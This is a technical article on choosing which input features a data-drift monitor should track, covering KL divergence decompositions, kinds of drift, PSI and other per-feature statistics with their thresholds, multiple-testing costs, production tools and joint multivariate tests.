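# Choosing which input features a distribution-shift monitor should track

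## What a drift monitor compares, and what each set of columns can reveal

A predictive model learns from past records how an outcome depends on a set of inputs. For example, a bank's credit model takes an applicant's income, debts and employment history (the inputs, or features, written X) and estimates the probability that the applicant will default (the outcome, written Y). The bank fits the model to old loans, for which it knows both X and Y, then uses it on new applicants, for whom it knows only X. This works as long as the new applicants resemble the old ones, meaning that both groups have the same joint distribution P(X,Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of inputs and outcome. Drift, or shift, is any change in that distribution over time, and a drift monitor is software that checks incoming data for it.

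The bank usually can't measure the model's accuracy right away, because outcomes arrive later than inputs. In card fraud, for example, customers typically have one to three months to dispute a transaction, so a faulty model can let fraud through for a long time before anyone can measure its accuracy (lecture notes for a Stanford course on machine learning systems, 2022). Most drift detection in industry therefore compares inputs, according to the same notes. The bank still has to choose which inputs to compare and whether to test them one at a time or together. Both choices limit what a monitor can find, however much data it has.

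### Two windows and a test

A monitor compares two samples of data rows. The reference window represents normal conditions (the training data, say, or a quiet month after launch), and the current window contains recent rows. The monitor tests whether the two could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines drift formally. Each moment t has its own distribution D_t, and there is drift if two moments picked at random have a positive probability of having different distributions. (The survey calls any such change "concept drift", but the term has a narrower meaning below.) Equivalently, the data and the time of arrival are statistically dependent, so a row's content carries some information about when it arrived. A window represents the average of D_t over a stretch of time, so a change that begins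 and ends inside one window shows up only in diluted form.

The monitor compares the two windows with a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between the samples and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, commonly 0.05. At that threshold, about 5% of comparisons without drift will still raise an alarm, and this share is the false positive rate. A test can also miss real drift, and its power is the probability that it detects a drift of a given size.

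Suppose 50% of applicants in the reference window own their home, compared with 55% in the current window. With 100 rows in each window, a standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.48, which is no evidence of a shift. With 1,000 rows in each, the p-value is 0.025, and with 10,000 it is around one in a trillion. If the true share has moved from 50% to 55%, a test at the 0.05 threshold will detect the change about 11% of the time with 100 rows per window, about 61% with 1,000, and practically always with 10,000.

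No number of rows is enough to detect every drift, because a drift can always be smaller. Hinder and colleagues conclude that it is sensible to control false alarms and accept missing some mild drifts, which usually do less damage. Very large windows can make even trivial drifts statistically significant. A move from 50% to 51% in windows of 100,000 rows gives a p-value below 0.00001, but quite possibly doesn't matter. According to a rule of thumb in Stanford's notes, a difference that shows up in a small sample is probably serious, while one that takes a huge sample to find is probably not worth worrying about. That seems right as a guide to the size of a drift, but it is a weaker guide to harm, because a large drift in a feature the model barely uses hardly changes its predictions.

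### Kinds of drift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome among cases with given inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the inputs among cases with a given outcome. Kinds of drift are usually named according to which factor changed.

Covariate drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Stanford's notes describe a company that uses a model to predict which free users will become paying ones. A marketing campaign brings in users with higher incomes, so the distribution of income changes, but a user with a given income is as likely to pay as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). In the notes' example, a three-bedroom apartment in San Francisco could cost $2,000,000 before COVID-19 and $1,500,000 at the start of the pandemic, even though its features were the same. The notes use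 the term only for cases in which P(X) stays the same, which we call pure concept drift here. Other writers call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".

In the second factorisation, label drift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when more patients have influenza in January but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. Label drift overlaps with the other kinds of drift. More influenza means more coughs and fevers, so P(X) changes too. A patient with a cough is also more likely to have influenza than before, so P(Y|X) changes as well.

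Covariate drift is easy to misclassify as label drift too. Stanford's notes give an example of covariate drift in which the training data contain more women over 40 than the deployment data, while the risk of breast cancer at a given age is the same. The notes also class this as label drift, on the grounds that a woman with cancer is equally likely to be over 40 in both sets, which is generally false. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 4% over 40 and 1% under 40, and that the share of women over 40 falls from 80% in training to 50% in deployment. The share of over-40s among the women with cancer then falls from 94% to 80%. Because P(X|Y) has changed, this is covariate drift and not label drift.

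The last kind is a dependence change, in which the features vary together in a new way while each feature's own distribution (its marginal distribution) stays the same. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) give a small example in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*. A model computes xz + y + z from three features x, y and z. The rows are (1,1,1), (2,2,2) and (3,3,3) in the reference data, and (3,1,2), (1,2,3) and (2,3,1) in the new data. Every column contains the values 1, 2 and 3 in both datasets, so each feature's histogram would be identical, but the model's outputs change from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6. Hinder and colleagues remark that in real data with dozens of columns, such changes are close to impossible for a person to spot without a machine's help.

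The taxonomy matters mainly because any inference from "the inputs changed" to "the model got worse" depends on the kind of drift. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, note that if the new distribution may differ from the old in any way, estimating a model's performance without labels is ill-posed, because the same unlabelled data are compatible with both good and bad performance. Anyone who draws conclusions about performance from inputs alone is therefore assuming something about the kind of drift, whether or not they state it.

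### KL divergence and its chain rule

To compare sets of columns one needs a measure of how much each set has changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is convenient for this because it splits exactly along the factors above. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the current one. For discrete data z,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_z q(z) · log [ q(z) / p(z) ]

The divergence is the average, over the current rows, of the logarithm of how many times more probable such a row has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives a short proof, using Jensen's inequality, that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

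KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. If the share of ones in a binary column rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then KL(Q‖P) = 0.8·log 1.6 + 0.2·log 0.4 = 0.193 nats, but KL(P‖Q) is 0.223. KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever the current data contain something that had probability zero in the reference, such as a new product category. These results are for the true distributions. Estimating the divergence from finite samples is a separate problem, discussed under joint tests.

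Now take z to be the pair (x,y). Because q(x,y) = q(x)·q(y|x) and likewise for p, the log-ratio breaks into a sum:

log [ q(x,y) / p(x,y) ] = log [ q(x) / p(x) ] + log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

Averaging both sides over the current distribution Q gives the chain rule:

KL(Q_XY‖P_XY) = KL(Q_X‖P_X) + Σ_x q(x) · KL(Q_Y|x‖P_Y|x)

The total drift equals the drift of the inputs plus the drift of the outcome given the inputs, averaged over the inputs the model currently receives. The second term is zero in covariate drift, and the first is zero in pure concept drift. A monitor without outcomes can estimate only the first term.

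The second term also affects model performance most directly. If the deployed model has learned the reference relationship perfectly, its predicted probabilities are p(y|x). Its average log loss on current data is then the average of −log p(y|x), whereas the best possible model would achieve the average of −log q(y|x). The difference is exactly the second term of the chain rule. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) prove a related bound in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*. For any model, the error on the training distribution plus the error on the test distribution is at least a fixed multiple of the concept drift between them. A model flexible enough to fit the old relationship will therefore be wrong about the new one.

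Drift in the inputs can still make a model less accurate. The argument assumed a perfect model, and real models fit well only where they had plenty of training data. Stanford's notes give the example of a classifier that detects COVID-19 from coughs recorded in quiet hospital rooms, but then has to work on phone recordings with traffic in the background, which it handles badly.

Federici and colleagues use a slightly different decomposition. They pool the two samples, let t mark which sample each row came from, and measure how much information the row carries about t. This total, I(X,Y;t), is the sum of a covariate part, I(X;t), and a concept part, I(Y;t|X). With equally large samples the total cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, because t has two equally likely values. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) points out that the closer the covariate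 part is to this limit, the less concept drift anyone can observe, even with every label available. If old and new inputs do not overlap, the observable concept drift is zero. For example, a monitor can detect whether applicants on a given income have become riskier only if both windows include applicants on that income.

### When a monitor can leave a feature out

The same algebra works inside the inputs. Split the features into a set S that the monitor tracks and the remainder R that it ignores. Then

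KL(Q_X‖P_X) = KL(Q_S‖P_S) + Σ_s q(s) · KL(Q_R|s‖P_R|s)

Neither term can be negative, so the divergence on S is never larger than the divergence on all features. The two are equal exactly when the last term is zero, which means that for every value s that occurs in the current data, the ignored features have the same distribution given s as they had before. This is the formal criterion for leaving features out without losing any divergence. Otherwise, the last term is the amount lost. Ghurye (1968) proved a general version of this result in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, extending work by Kullback and Leibler.

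Under this criterion, a feature can be safe to ignore even if its own histogram has moved a great deal. If incomes rise but the relationship between income and rent stays the same, then rent adds nothing to a monitor that already tracks income. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) has a theorem for the causal version of this case: when something changes the distribution of a cause but not the mechanism from cause to effect, the divergence of the effect is at most that of the cause. So if a team knows which columns are upstream and trusts the mechanism to hold, the upstream columns are the ones to watch. Conversely, a feature whose histogram has not moved at all may be indispensable, as the first worked example below shows.

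Like dropping columns, binning a feature, projecting several features onto one score or replacing a row with the model's prediction discards information and cannot increase the KL divergence. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if the ratio q(x)/p(x) depends on x only through that summary. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) credits Kullback and Leibler with observing that a summary preserves the whole divergence if and only if it is sufficient.

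Amoukou and colleagues use the criterion to find which features are responsible for a drift. They reweight each row of the reference data by q(s)/p(s), which gives the features in S their current distribution while everything else keeps its old relationship to S. If the reweighted data fully match the current data, S accounts for the whole drift, and the smallest such set is the one to report. They also allow conditioning on the outcome Y. In a "sparse joint shift", the distribution of the remaining features given both S and Y is unchanged.

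Dropping R is harmless for questions about the outcome if P(Y|X), for the full set of inputs X, and P(R|S) are both unchanged. Their product is the joint distribution of R and Y given S, so P(Y|S) is also unchanged, and covariate drift in the full set of columns still looks like covariate drift when only S is kept. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) uses roughly this combination of conditions to define sparse covariate shift. If P(R|S) changes, P(Y|S) can change even though P(Y|X) has not, and an analyst who has only S will then report concept drift.

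The criterion depends on Q, which is unknown when the monitor goes live. A set of features that preserves all the evidence of one drift can miss the next one entirely. Leaving a feature out in advance therefore assumes that its relationship to the tracked features will hold under any later drift. That assumption looks safest when the feature is an exact function of the others, such as an age that a pipeline computes from a date of birth, but an error can break even that relationship. Among the changes that degrade models, Stanford's notes mention an age feature that switches from years to months and a pipeline bug that turned a feature into missing values. A monitor that tracked only the date of birth would have registered no change in either case, even though the model was receiving wrong or missing values.

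### Two worked examples

Both examples are constructed, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

In example (a), a card company has two binary features: whether the customer's phone is abroad and whether the purchase takes place abroad. The model flags a purchase when the two differ. In the reference window, the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four combinations have probability 0.25 each. In the current window, the features agree more often. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 0.4 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 0.1 each.

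Example (b) has a single binary input, the product line (A or B, half of sales each), and the outcome is whether the customer returns the item. At first, customers return 80% of A and 20% of B. Then the two rates swap. For each line, the model predicts the outcome that was more likely in the reference window.

| Columns compared | KL in (a), nats | KL in (b), nats |
|---|---|---|
| Each input on its own | 0 | 0 |
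| All inputs together | 0.193 | 0 |
| The model's prediction on its own | 0.193 | 0 |
| The outcome on its own | depends on the outcome | 0 |
| Inputs and outcome together | at least 0.193 | 0.832 |

In (a), the share of phones abroad is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 in the current window, the same as before, and the share of purchases abroad is also unchanged. Both marginal divergences are therefore zero. The joint divergence is 0.8·log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2·log(0.1/0.25) = 0.193 nats. Because the reference features were independent and the marginals have not moved, this is also the mutual information between the two features in the current data, the standard measure of how much information one gives about the other. The share of purchases the model flags falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but tests that check each feature separately can't detect the change. Each will raise an alarm only at its false positive rate, however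 many rows it uses.

The single yes-or-no column in the third row of the table (do the two features differ?) keeps the entire 0.193 nats because it is a sufficient summary for this particular drift. When the features differ, (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely both before and after the drift, and when they agree, so are (0,0) and (1,1). The model happens to compute this column. If it had used only the phone's location, its prediction distribution would not have changed.

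In (b) the inputs have not changed, so the first term of the chain rule is zero and the second term accounts for all of the drift. For line A the probability of a return falls from 0.8 to 0.2, which gives a divergence of 0.2·log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8·log(0.8/0.2) = 0.832 nats. Line B has the same divergence by symmetry, so the average is also 0.832. The model's accuracy drops from 80% to 20%, but its predictions depend only on the inputs, so they are half "return" and half "keep" both before and after. The overall return rate is also 50% in both windows, so a monitor that tested the outcomes as a separate column would find nothing. If the monitor compared each outcome together with its input, twenty rows would usually be enough to detect the change.

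The conclusion from (b) is general. If P(X) is the same in both windows, then anything one can compute from X, by any choice of features and any test, has the same distribution in both windows as well. No choice of input features reveals pure concept drift without some information on outcomes. (Which information, and how little of it will do, is a matter for the discussion of predictions and delayed labels.)

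Whether a concept drift is pure depends on which columns X includes. Suppose returns in (b) really depend on the factory. Line A used to come from a bad factory and line B from a good one, and the supplier has swapped them. P(Y|factory) has not changed, but the pairing of lines with factories has. If the factory is added to the inputs, this is a dependence change, and a joint test of the two columns will detect it before any item is returned. Per-feature tests will still miss it, since each factory makes half the goods both before and after the swap. Federici and colleagues describe the general case, in which there is no concept drift given one input but plenty given another input alone. So collecting a column that records a cause of the outcome can turn a drift that no input monitor could detect into a detectable change in the inputs.

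### Duplicated features and summed scores

Many monitoring dashboards compute a divergence for each feature, but the sum of these divergences can be smaller or larger than the joint divergence of the whole data set. In example (a), the sum was zero while the joint divergence was 0.193 nats. For the opposite case, suppose a binary column goes from 50% to 80% ones, a divergence of 0.193 nats, and the table contains ten copies of it under different names. The per-feature divergences sum to 1.93 nats, but the joint divergence is still 0.193 because the first copy determines the other nine, so their terms in the chain rule are zero.

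The general relation between the two quantities is

KL(Q‖P) − Σ_i KL(Q_i‖P_i) = E_Q[ log q(x)/∏q_i(x_i) ] − E_Q[ log p(x)/∏p_i(x_i) ]

where Q_i and P_i are the marginal distributions of feature i and E_Q is an average over current data. The first term on the right measures how strongly the features depend on one another now. The second measures, on the same rows, how strongly the reference distribution already tied such values together. If the reference features were independent, the second term vanishes and the sum can only understate the joint drift, as MIT OpenCourseWare's notes also show. With duplicates the second term wins.

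Production tables rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but they often contain near-copies, such as a balance in two currencies, seven-day and thirty-day averages of the same count, or a postcode and a city. A drift score summed across columns counts a drift roughly once for every near-copy of the feature that drifted. If income is stored in six columns, a modest drift in income can therefore outrank a larger drift in a feature that appears only once.

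## Testing each feature separately

Most drift monitors run per-feature tests, each of which compares one feature's marginal distribution in the two windows. The monitor first summarises the feature in each window. For a categorical feature, it computes the share of rows in each category. For a numeric feature, it either counts the values in each bin or computes the empirical distribution function, which gives the share of rows at or below each value. It then computes a statistic that grows as the two summaries move apart, and raises an alarm when the statistic or its p-value crosses a threshold.

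### Six statistics on one example

Suppose a column's reference rows have a share of 0.25 in each of four bins, and its current rows have shares of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40. In the table, p_j and q_j are the reference and current shares of bin j, F_P and F_Q are the corresponding distribution functions, and M is the average of the two histograms. Logarithms are natural.

| Statistic | Formula | Suitable data | Value in the example |
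|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) | max_x abs[F_Q(x) − F_P(x)] | continuous numbers, no bins needed | 0.15 |
| Chi-square, n rows in each window | n · Σ_j (q_j − p_j)² / (q_j + p_j) | categories, binned numbers | 65 for n = 1,000 |
| KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) | Σ_j q_j · log(q_j / p_j) | categories, binned numbers | 0.067 |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence | ½ KL(Q‖M) + ½ KL(P‖M) | categories, including new ones; binned numbers | 0.016 |
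| PSI | Σ_j (q_j − p_j) · log(q_j / p_j) | categories, binned numbers | 0.133 |
| Wasserstein distance | ∫ abs[F_Q(x) − F_P(x)] dx | numbers with a meaningful unit | 0.40 bin widths |

The four bins contribute 0.051, 0.011, 0 and 0.071 to the PSI, so over half of it comes from the last bin. The PSI is also the sum of the two KL divergences, KL(Q‖P) = 0.067 and KL(P‖Q) = 0.066.

KL, JS, PSI and chi-square are close relatives. When the drift is small, KL is about half the PSI and JS about an eighth of it, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of threshold. A PSI of 0.1 corresponds to a JS divergence of only about 0.0125, and a team that carries the number 0.1 over from one to the other has made its monitor far more lenient. (Some software also reports the square root of the JS divergence, which is 0.128 in the example.)

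Unlike the other measures, KS and Wasserstein use the order of the values. Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability* that PSI treats every variable as categorical. If the 0.20 and 0.40 bins are swapped, the PSI is still 0.133, but the Wasserstein distance halves to 0.20 bin widths and the KS statistic falls to 0.10, because the extra rows are now closer to the bins they came from. This sensitivity to order is probably desirable for an ordered quantity such as income.

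With n rows in each window, the 5% critical value of the KS statistic is about 1.36·√(2/n) for any continuous distribution, or 0.061 for 1,000 rows. For discrete data, the critical value depends on the share of reference data at each value, as Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) note in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. The Wasserstein distance has no universal critical value and depends on the unit, so an income shift is a hundred times larger in cents than in dollars. Dividing the distance by the reference standard deviation at least makes columns comparable.

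### Bin edges, empty bins and missing values

*Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, from the documentation for the statistics package Minitab, describes a common binning method. The analyst sorts the reference data and divides them into bins of about 10% each. Tied values stay in the same bin, and if the last bin is less than half the intended size, it is merged with the one before. The current rows then go into the same bins. The bin edges have to stay fixed, because recomputing them from the current window would put about 10% of the rows in every bin even if the distribution had shifted, and the PSI would always be close to zero.

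Coarser bins can hide a drift. Merging the example's four bins into two gives reference shares of 0.50 and 0.50 and current shares of 0.35 and 0.65, which lowers the PSI from 0.133 to 0.093. By the usual rule of thumb, the result changes from "investigate" to "no change". *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an extreme case in which ten bins that each held 10% of customers now alternate between 5% and 15%, for a PSI of 0.275. Merging neighbouring bins leaves five that each hold 20%, as before, so the PSI is zero. Equal-width bins are even riskier for skewed data. If one reference customer earns a million dollars, ten equal-width bins put everybody below $100,000 into a single bin, and income changes within that range cannot affect the PSI.

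An empty bin makes PSI undefined, because the formula then contains the logarithm of zero or a division by zero. Software handles this in different ways, and the choice can determine most of the score. Suppose the example's current shares were 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Potgieter and colleagues define the index so that bins without current rows contribute nothing, which gives a PSI of 0.17 here. Replacing the zero with 0.01 gives 0.95, and replacing it with 0.0001 gives 2.13. Skipping the bin seems the worst option for a monitor, because the score then omits the loss of a quarter of the old population. The JS divergence is 0.108 and needs no such convention, because M is positive wherever either window has rows.

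Missing values need their own bin. Suppose 2% of a column was missing in the reference window and 20% is missing now, while the remaining values have the same distribution as before. The PSI is 0.45 with a bin for missing values, but zero if the monitor drops incomplete rows first. Filling the gaps with the reference mean also hides the change from a test of means, though it leaves a spike in the histogram. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a loan model trained on applications that always included the applicant's age. The lender later made age optional, and a rule on the column alerted the model's owners.

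### Where the PSI cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher PSI may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to page 106 of a 1994 work by Lewis, who offered them in an example without formulating a statistical hypothesis. The example was about the distribution of credit scores, the output of a single model, but monitors now apply the same thresholds to dozens of input columns. Yurdakul (2018) observes in the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use the thresholds without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed changes.

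Those rates depend on the number of rows and bins. If there is no drift and the reference shares are known exactly, n·PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of current rows and B is the number of bins. If the reference window is itself a sample of m rows, its sampling noise also raises PSI, and the average PSI without drift is about (B − 1)·(1/n + 1/m). With ten bins and 100 rows in each window, that average is 0.18, which falls in the "investigate" band even though there is no drift.

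Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings, with known reference shares, and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25:

| Current rows | No drift, 5 bins | No drift, 10 bins | True PSI 0.1, 5 bins | True PSI 0.1, 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

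They conclude that the cut-off triggers too many rebuilds in small samples and too few in large ones. The claim about small samples is hard to dispute, because with 50 rows and ten bins, nearly a quarter of stable populations would trigger a rebuild. The claim about large samples is more debatable. If the true PSI is 0.1, an exact measurement would never reach 0.25, so a monitor that raises no alarm at 500 rows is applying Lewis's rule correctly. Whether it should have raised one depends on how much damage a shift of that size does, which the simulation didn't measure.

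For large portfolios, du Pisanie and Visagie reach a similar result. Using ten bins, they drew a million samples without drift at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows, and no sample had a PSI as high as 0.1. The critical value, which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time, is about 16.9/n for n rows, or 0.017 for 1,000 rows and 0.00017 for 100,000. The numerator rises with the number of bins, and in their runs with 100,000 rows it was 9.5 for five bins and 30.2 for twenty. They also consider a portfolio in which one of ten equal buckets shrinks to 5% and another grows to 15%, which gives a PSI of 0.055 at any sample size. Among 100 customers this could easily be chance, but among 10,000 it is more than thirty times the critical value. Lewis's rule calls for no action in either case.

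A team can find the critical value for its own column by simulation, as du Pisanie and Visagie did. The team draws n rows at random from the reference shares, computes the PSI, repeats this many times and takes the value that only 5% of the results exceed. If the reference window is small, the team should also redraw that window in each repetition.

### Significance and size

A critical value found in this way can show whether chance could explain the difference, but not how large the difference is. Trivial drifts, like the earlier move from 50% to 51%, become significant in very large windows because a test statistic grows with n. Chi-square, for instance, is n multiplied by a quantity that depends only on the shares (0.065 in the four-bin example). An effect size, such as the PSI or the KS distance, leaves out the factor n, so more rows make it more precise without making it larger.

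*Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the age, sex and cancer type of patients in US cancer registry data between years, with hundreds of thousands of patients in each year. Most chi-square tests were significant even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but Cramér's V, an effect size that runs from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09. For example, the male share fell from 50.3% in 2000 to 48.2% in 2020. The published counts give a chi-square statistic of about 218 for that change, with a p-value close to zero, but a Cramér's V of 0.02.

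The same paper shows how easily a scaling error can make a threshold misleading. It takes its largest PSI, 2.96 for age in 2000 against 2016, as evidence of a substantial change, but the calculation uses percentages where the formula needs proportions, which multiplies the result by 100. On the usual scale the PSI is 0.03, well under Lewis's lower cut-off and consistent with the small Cramér's V.

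An effect size alone isn't enough either, since in a small window it is mostly noise. A monitor can instead raise an alarm only when the difference is both significant and large, or it can build a tolerance for small shifts into the null hypothesis. Potgieter and colleagues take the second approach, using a statistic that sums (q_j − p_j)²/p_j over the bins. Under their null hypothesis, every bin's share can move by up to a chosen δ, and they compute the critical value for the worst case within that limit. They use a second, looser tolerance to separate "monitor more closely" from "rebuild".

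This is a better question to test, but the result depends heavily on the tolerance, δ. The paper recommends setting δ to a multiple of the standard error of a bin's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. In its own applications, the tolerance is about 2 customers per bin where 10 are expected (50 customers, five bins), but only about 15 where 500 are expected (10,000 customers, twenty bins). In the larger sample, a 3% change in a bin's size reaches the limit, which brings back much of the oversensitivity the tolerance was meant to prevent. A team that knows how large a change would matter to its business should probably base δ on that and check that its windows are large enough to test it.

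### The cost of testing many features

The more features a monitor tests, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it tests ten independent features at the 5% level and nothing has drifted, at least one alarm occurs in 40% of comparisons. With 100 features, the figure is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so when a monitor tests k features, a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/k. The chance of any false alarm is then at most the sum of the individual chances, k · 0.05/k = 5%, whether or not the features are independent.

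Testing each feature separately reduces statistical power. Suppose the mean of one feature moves by 0.1 standard deviations between two windows of 2,000 rows each, and the monitor compares the means with a two-sided t-test. The expected difference is then 3.16 standard errors.

| Features tested | Level for each test | Critical value, standard errors | Power for the drifted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
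| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.81 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3.48 | 37% |

With 100 features, the monitor misses this drift more often than it finds it. Restoring the 89% detection rate takes about 4,400 rows per window, a little over twice as many. A team with plenty of data can do that, but one with a few hundred rows a week would do better to test fewer columns. The correction is also stricter than necessary when features overlap. If ten columns are exact copies of one another, either all of them raise an alarm or none do, and the actual false positive rate is 0.5%.

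### How production tools implement the tests

SageMaker Model Monitor, part of Amazon's cloud service for hosting models, analyses data in hourly batches. Nigenda and colleagues wanted tests that non-experts could tune, and chose two that include a tolerance ε. One is a variant of the t-test that checks whether the two means differ by more than ε. They call the other a variant of the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, but define its distance as the largest difference between corresponding bars of the two histograms, not between the distribution functions. This distance can differ considerably from the textbook KS statistic. If the lower five of ten equal bins fall from 0.10 to 0.08 and the upper five rise to 0.12, each bar moves by only 0.02, while the textbook statistic is 0.10. Someone who chose ε with the textbook version in mind would miss this steady upward shift. However, the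 bar version also works for categories, which have no order.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's data-validation system, which also uses the largest change in any one value's share. According to Colyer's summary in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, teams found thresholds on KL divergence or cosine similarity hard to interpret. A limit of 0.01 on the largest change is easier to understand, because it means that no category's share may rise or fall by more than one percentage point. But a category that doubles from 0.5% to 1% would stay within this limit, even if it contained all the fraud.

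Google Cloud's `ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW` function compares training data with serving data (the data a deployed model receives), using separate metrics and thresholds for categorical and numerical columns. It computes statistics only for columns that appear in both datasets, so a column that disappears gets no drift score and needs a separate check. If the model includes a preprocessing step, the function compares the values from before that step, so it would not detect an error introduced during preprocessing.

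The dashboard of DataRobot, a commercial machine-learning platform, uses PSI with a default threshold of 0.15, which is between Lewis's two cut-offs. The four-bin example, at 0.133, would not exceed it. According to DataRobot's *Data drift*, the dashboard tracks up to 25 features by default. It divides the training range of each numerical column into ten bins and adds one bin for values above that range, one for values below it, and one for missing values. For categorical columns, it tracks the 25 most frequent values, pools the rest as "others" and puts values absent from the training data in a "new levels" bin. Pooling keeps rare categories from producing noise, but a shift from one pooled category to another does not change the score. For text, the dashboard compares the share of rows that contain each of the 1,000 most frequent words.

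### What per-feature tests catch and miss

Per-feature tests need little storage because the monitor doesn't have to keep the rows. To compute a mean over any set of hours, it can store a total and a count for each hour and add them up. It can combine hourly histograms in the same way, with a small error. Nigenda and colleagues note that an approximation with error ε takes roughly 1/ε space, compared with 1/ε² for a random sample, so at 1% error it takes about a hundredth of the space. But summaries of single columns don't record which values occurred together, so the monitor can't use them to run a joint test later. Model Monitor also keeps a sample of rows for statistics it can't compute from its summaries.

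The results are also easy to read. Each alarm is tied to one column, and comparing two histograms usually shows what changed. This makes the method especially good at catching broken pipelines, which tend to cause a large change in one column. If a supplier switches a length from feet to inches, every value becomes twelve times larger, and almost any statistic with almost any threshold will detect it. Simple rules that check for wrong data types, too many missing values or previously unseen categories catch many other faults before a test is needed.

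Rules and tests of this kind still miss many problems. Shankar, Fawaz and Gyllstrom (2023) report that data pipelines at Meta had rules about the expected format of the data but many corruptions still occurred, so they call such rules necessary but not sufficient. They also found existing drift detection techniques too imprecise for production because too many alarms were false. Their own method averaged 2.1 times the precision of a baseline on data from Instagram.

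Per-feature tests cannot detect a change that affects only the dependence between features, whatever thresholds they use, because each feature's marginal distribution stays the same. They can also miss small shifts across many features. Suppose fifty independent features each shift by 0.03 standard deviations, with 2,000 rows per window. With the Bonferroni correction, at least one per-feature test would raise an alarm about 38% of the time. A single test on the sum of the fifty squared differences, with each difference measured in standard errors, would detect the same drift about 96% of the time.

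## Testing the features together

A joint test compares whole rows, so it can respond both to a change in one feature and to a change in how features vary together. The joint KL divergence measures both, but a monitor has to estimate it from two samples. In example (a), which has two binary features, the monitor could count how often each of the four combinations occurs. With more features, or with numeric ones, most combinations occur once or never, so counting no longer works.

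### Why a plain grid fails

Ten features with ten bins each give 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, cells. Suppose each window contains 10,000 rows spread evenly over the grid. The reference rows occupy about one cell in a million, and the chance that any of the 10,000 current rows lands in an occupied cell is about 1%. Nearly every current row falls where the reference share is zero, so the estimate of KL(Q‖P) is infinite whether or not the data have drifted.

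*QuantTree* (2018) points out that the number of cells in a regular grid grows exponentially with the number of features. Coarser bins only postpone the problem, since even two bins per feature give 1,024 cells for ten features and over a million for twenty. Real data cluster, which helps somewhat.

### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams* (Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) uses a tree, called a kdq-tree, to make more cells where there are more rows. The tree starts with one cell containing every row, halves it along the first feature, halves the resulting cells along the second, and so on. It stops dividing a cell that has few rows or is very small. The monitor then counts each window's rows in the final cells, adds a small constant to each count so that no share is zero, and computes the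 KL divergence as for any histogram.

The monitor sets the alarm threshold with a bootstrap, which works like the simulated critical value for PSI. It draws many pairs of samples from the reference distribution, with the same sizes as the two windows, and uses the divergence that only 5% of the pairs exceed.

The tree avoids empty cells, but the number of rows limits how many cells it can make. If it stops splitting when cells have fewer than 100 rows, 10,000 evenly spread rows allow about seven rounds of halving. A tree that takes ten features in turn will split on only seven of them, once each, so drift confined to the other three can't change any cell's count. Published assessments are consistent with this limit. *Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2023) cites experiments that found the method unsuitable for high-dimensional data, and *Sequential Testing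 on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) cites an earlier study for "catastrophic miss rates" at ten dimensions or more.

*QuantTree* builds its cells by repeatedly cutting off a preset share of the reference rows along a randomly chosen feature. For continuous data, the chance variation in the cell counts then doesn't depend on the data's distribution, so a team can compute the threshold once, in advance. The number of rows still limits the number of cells.

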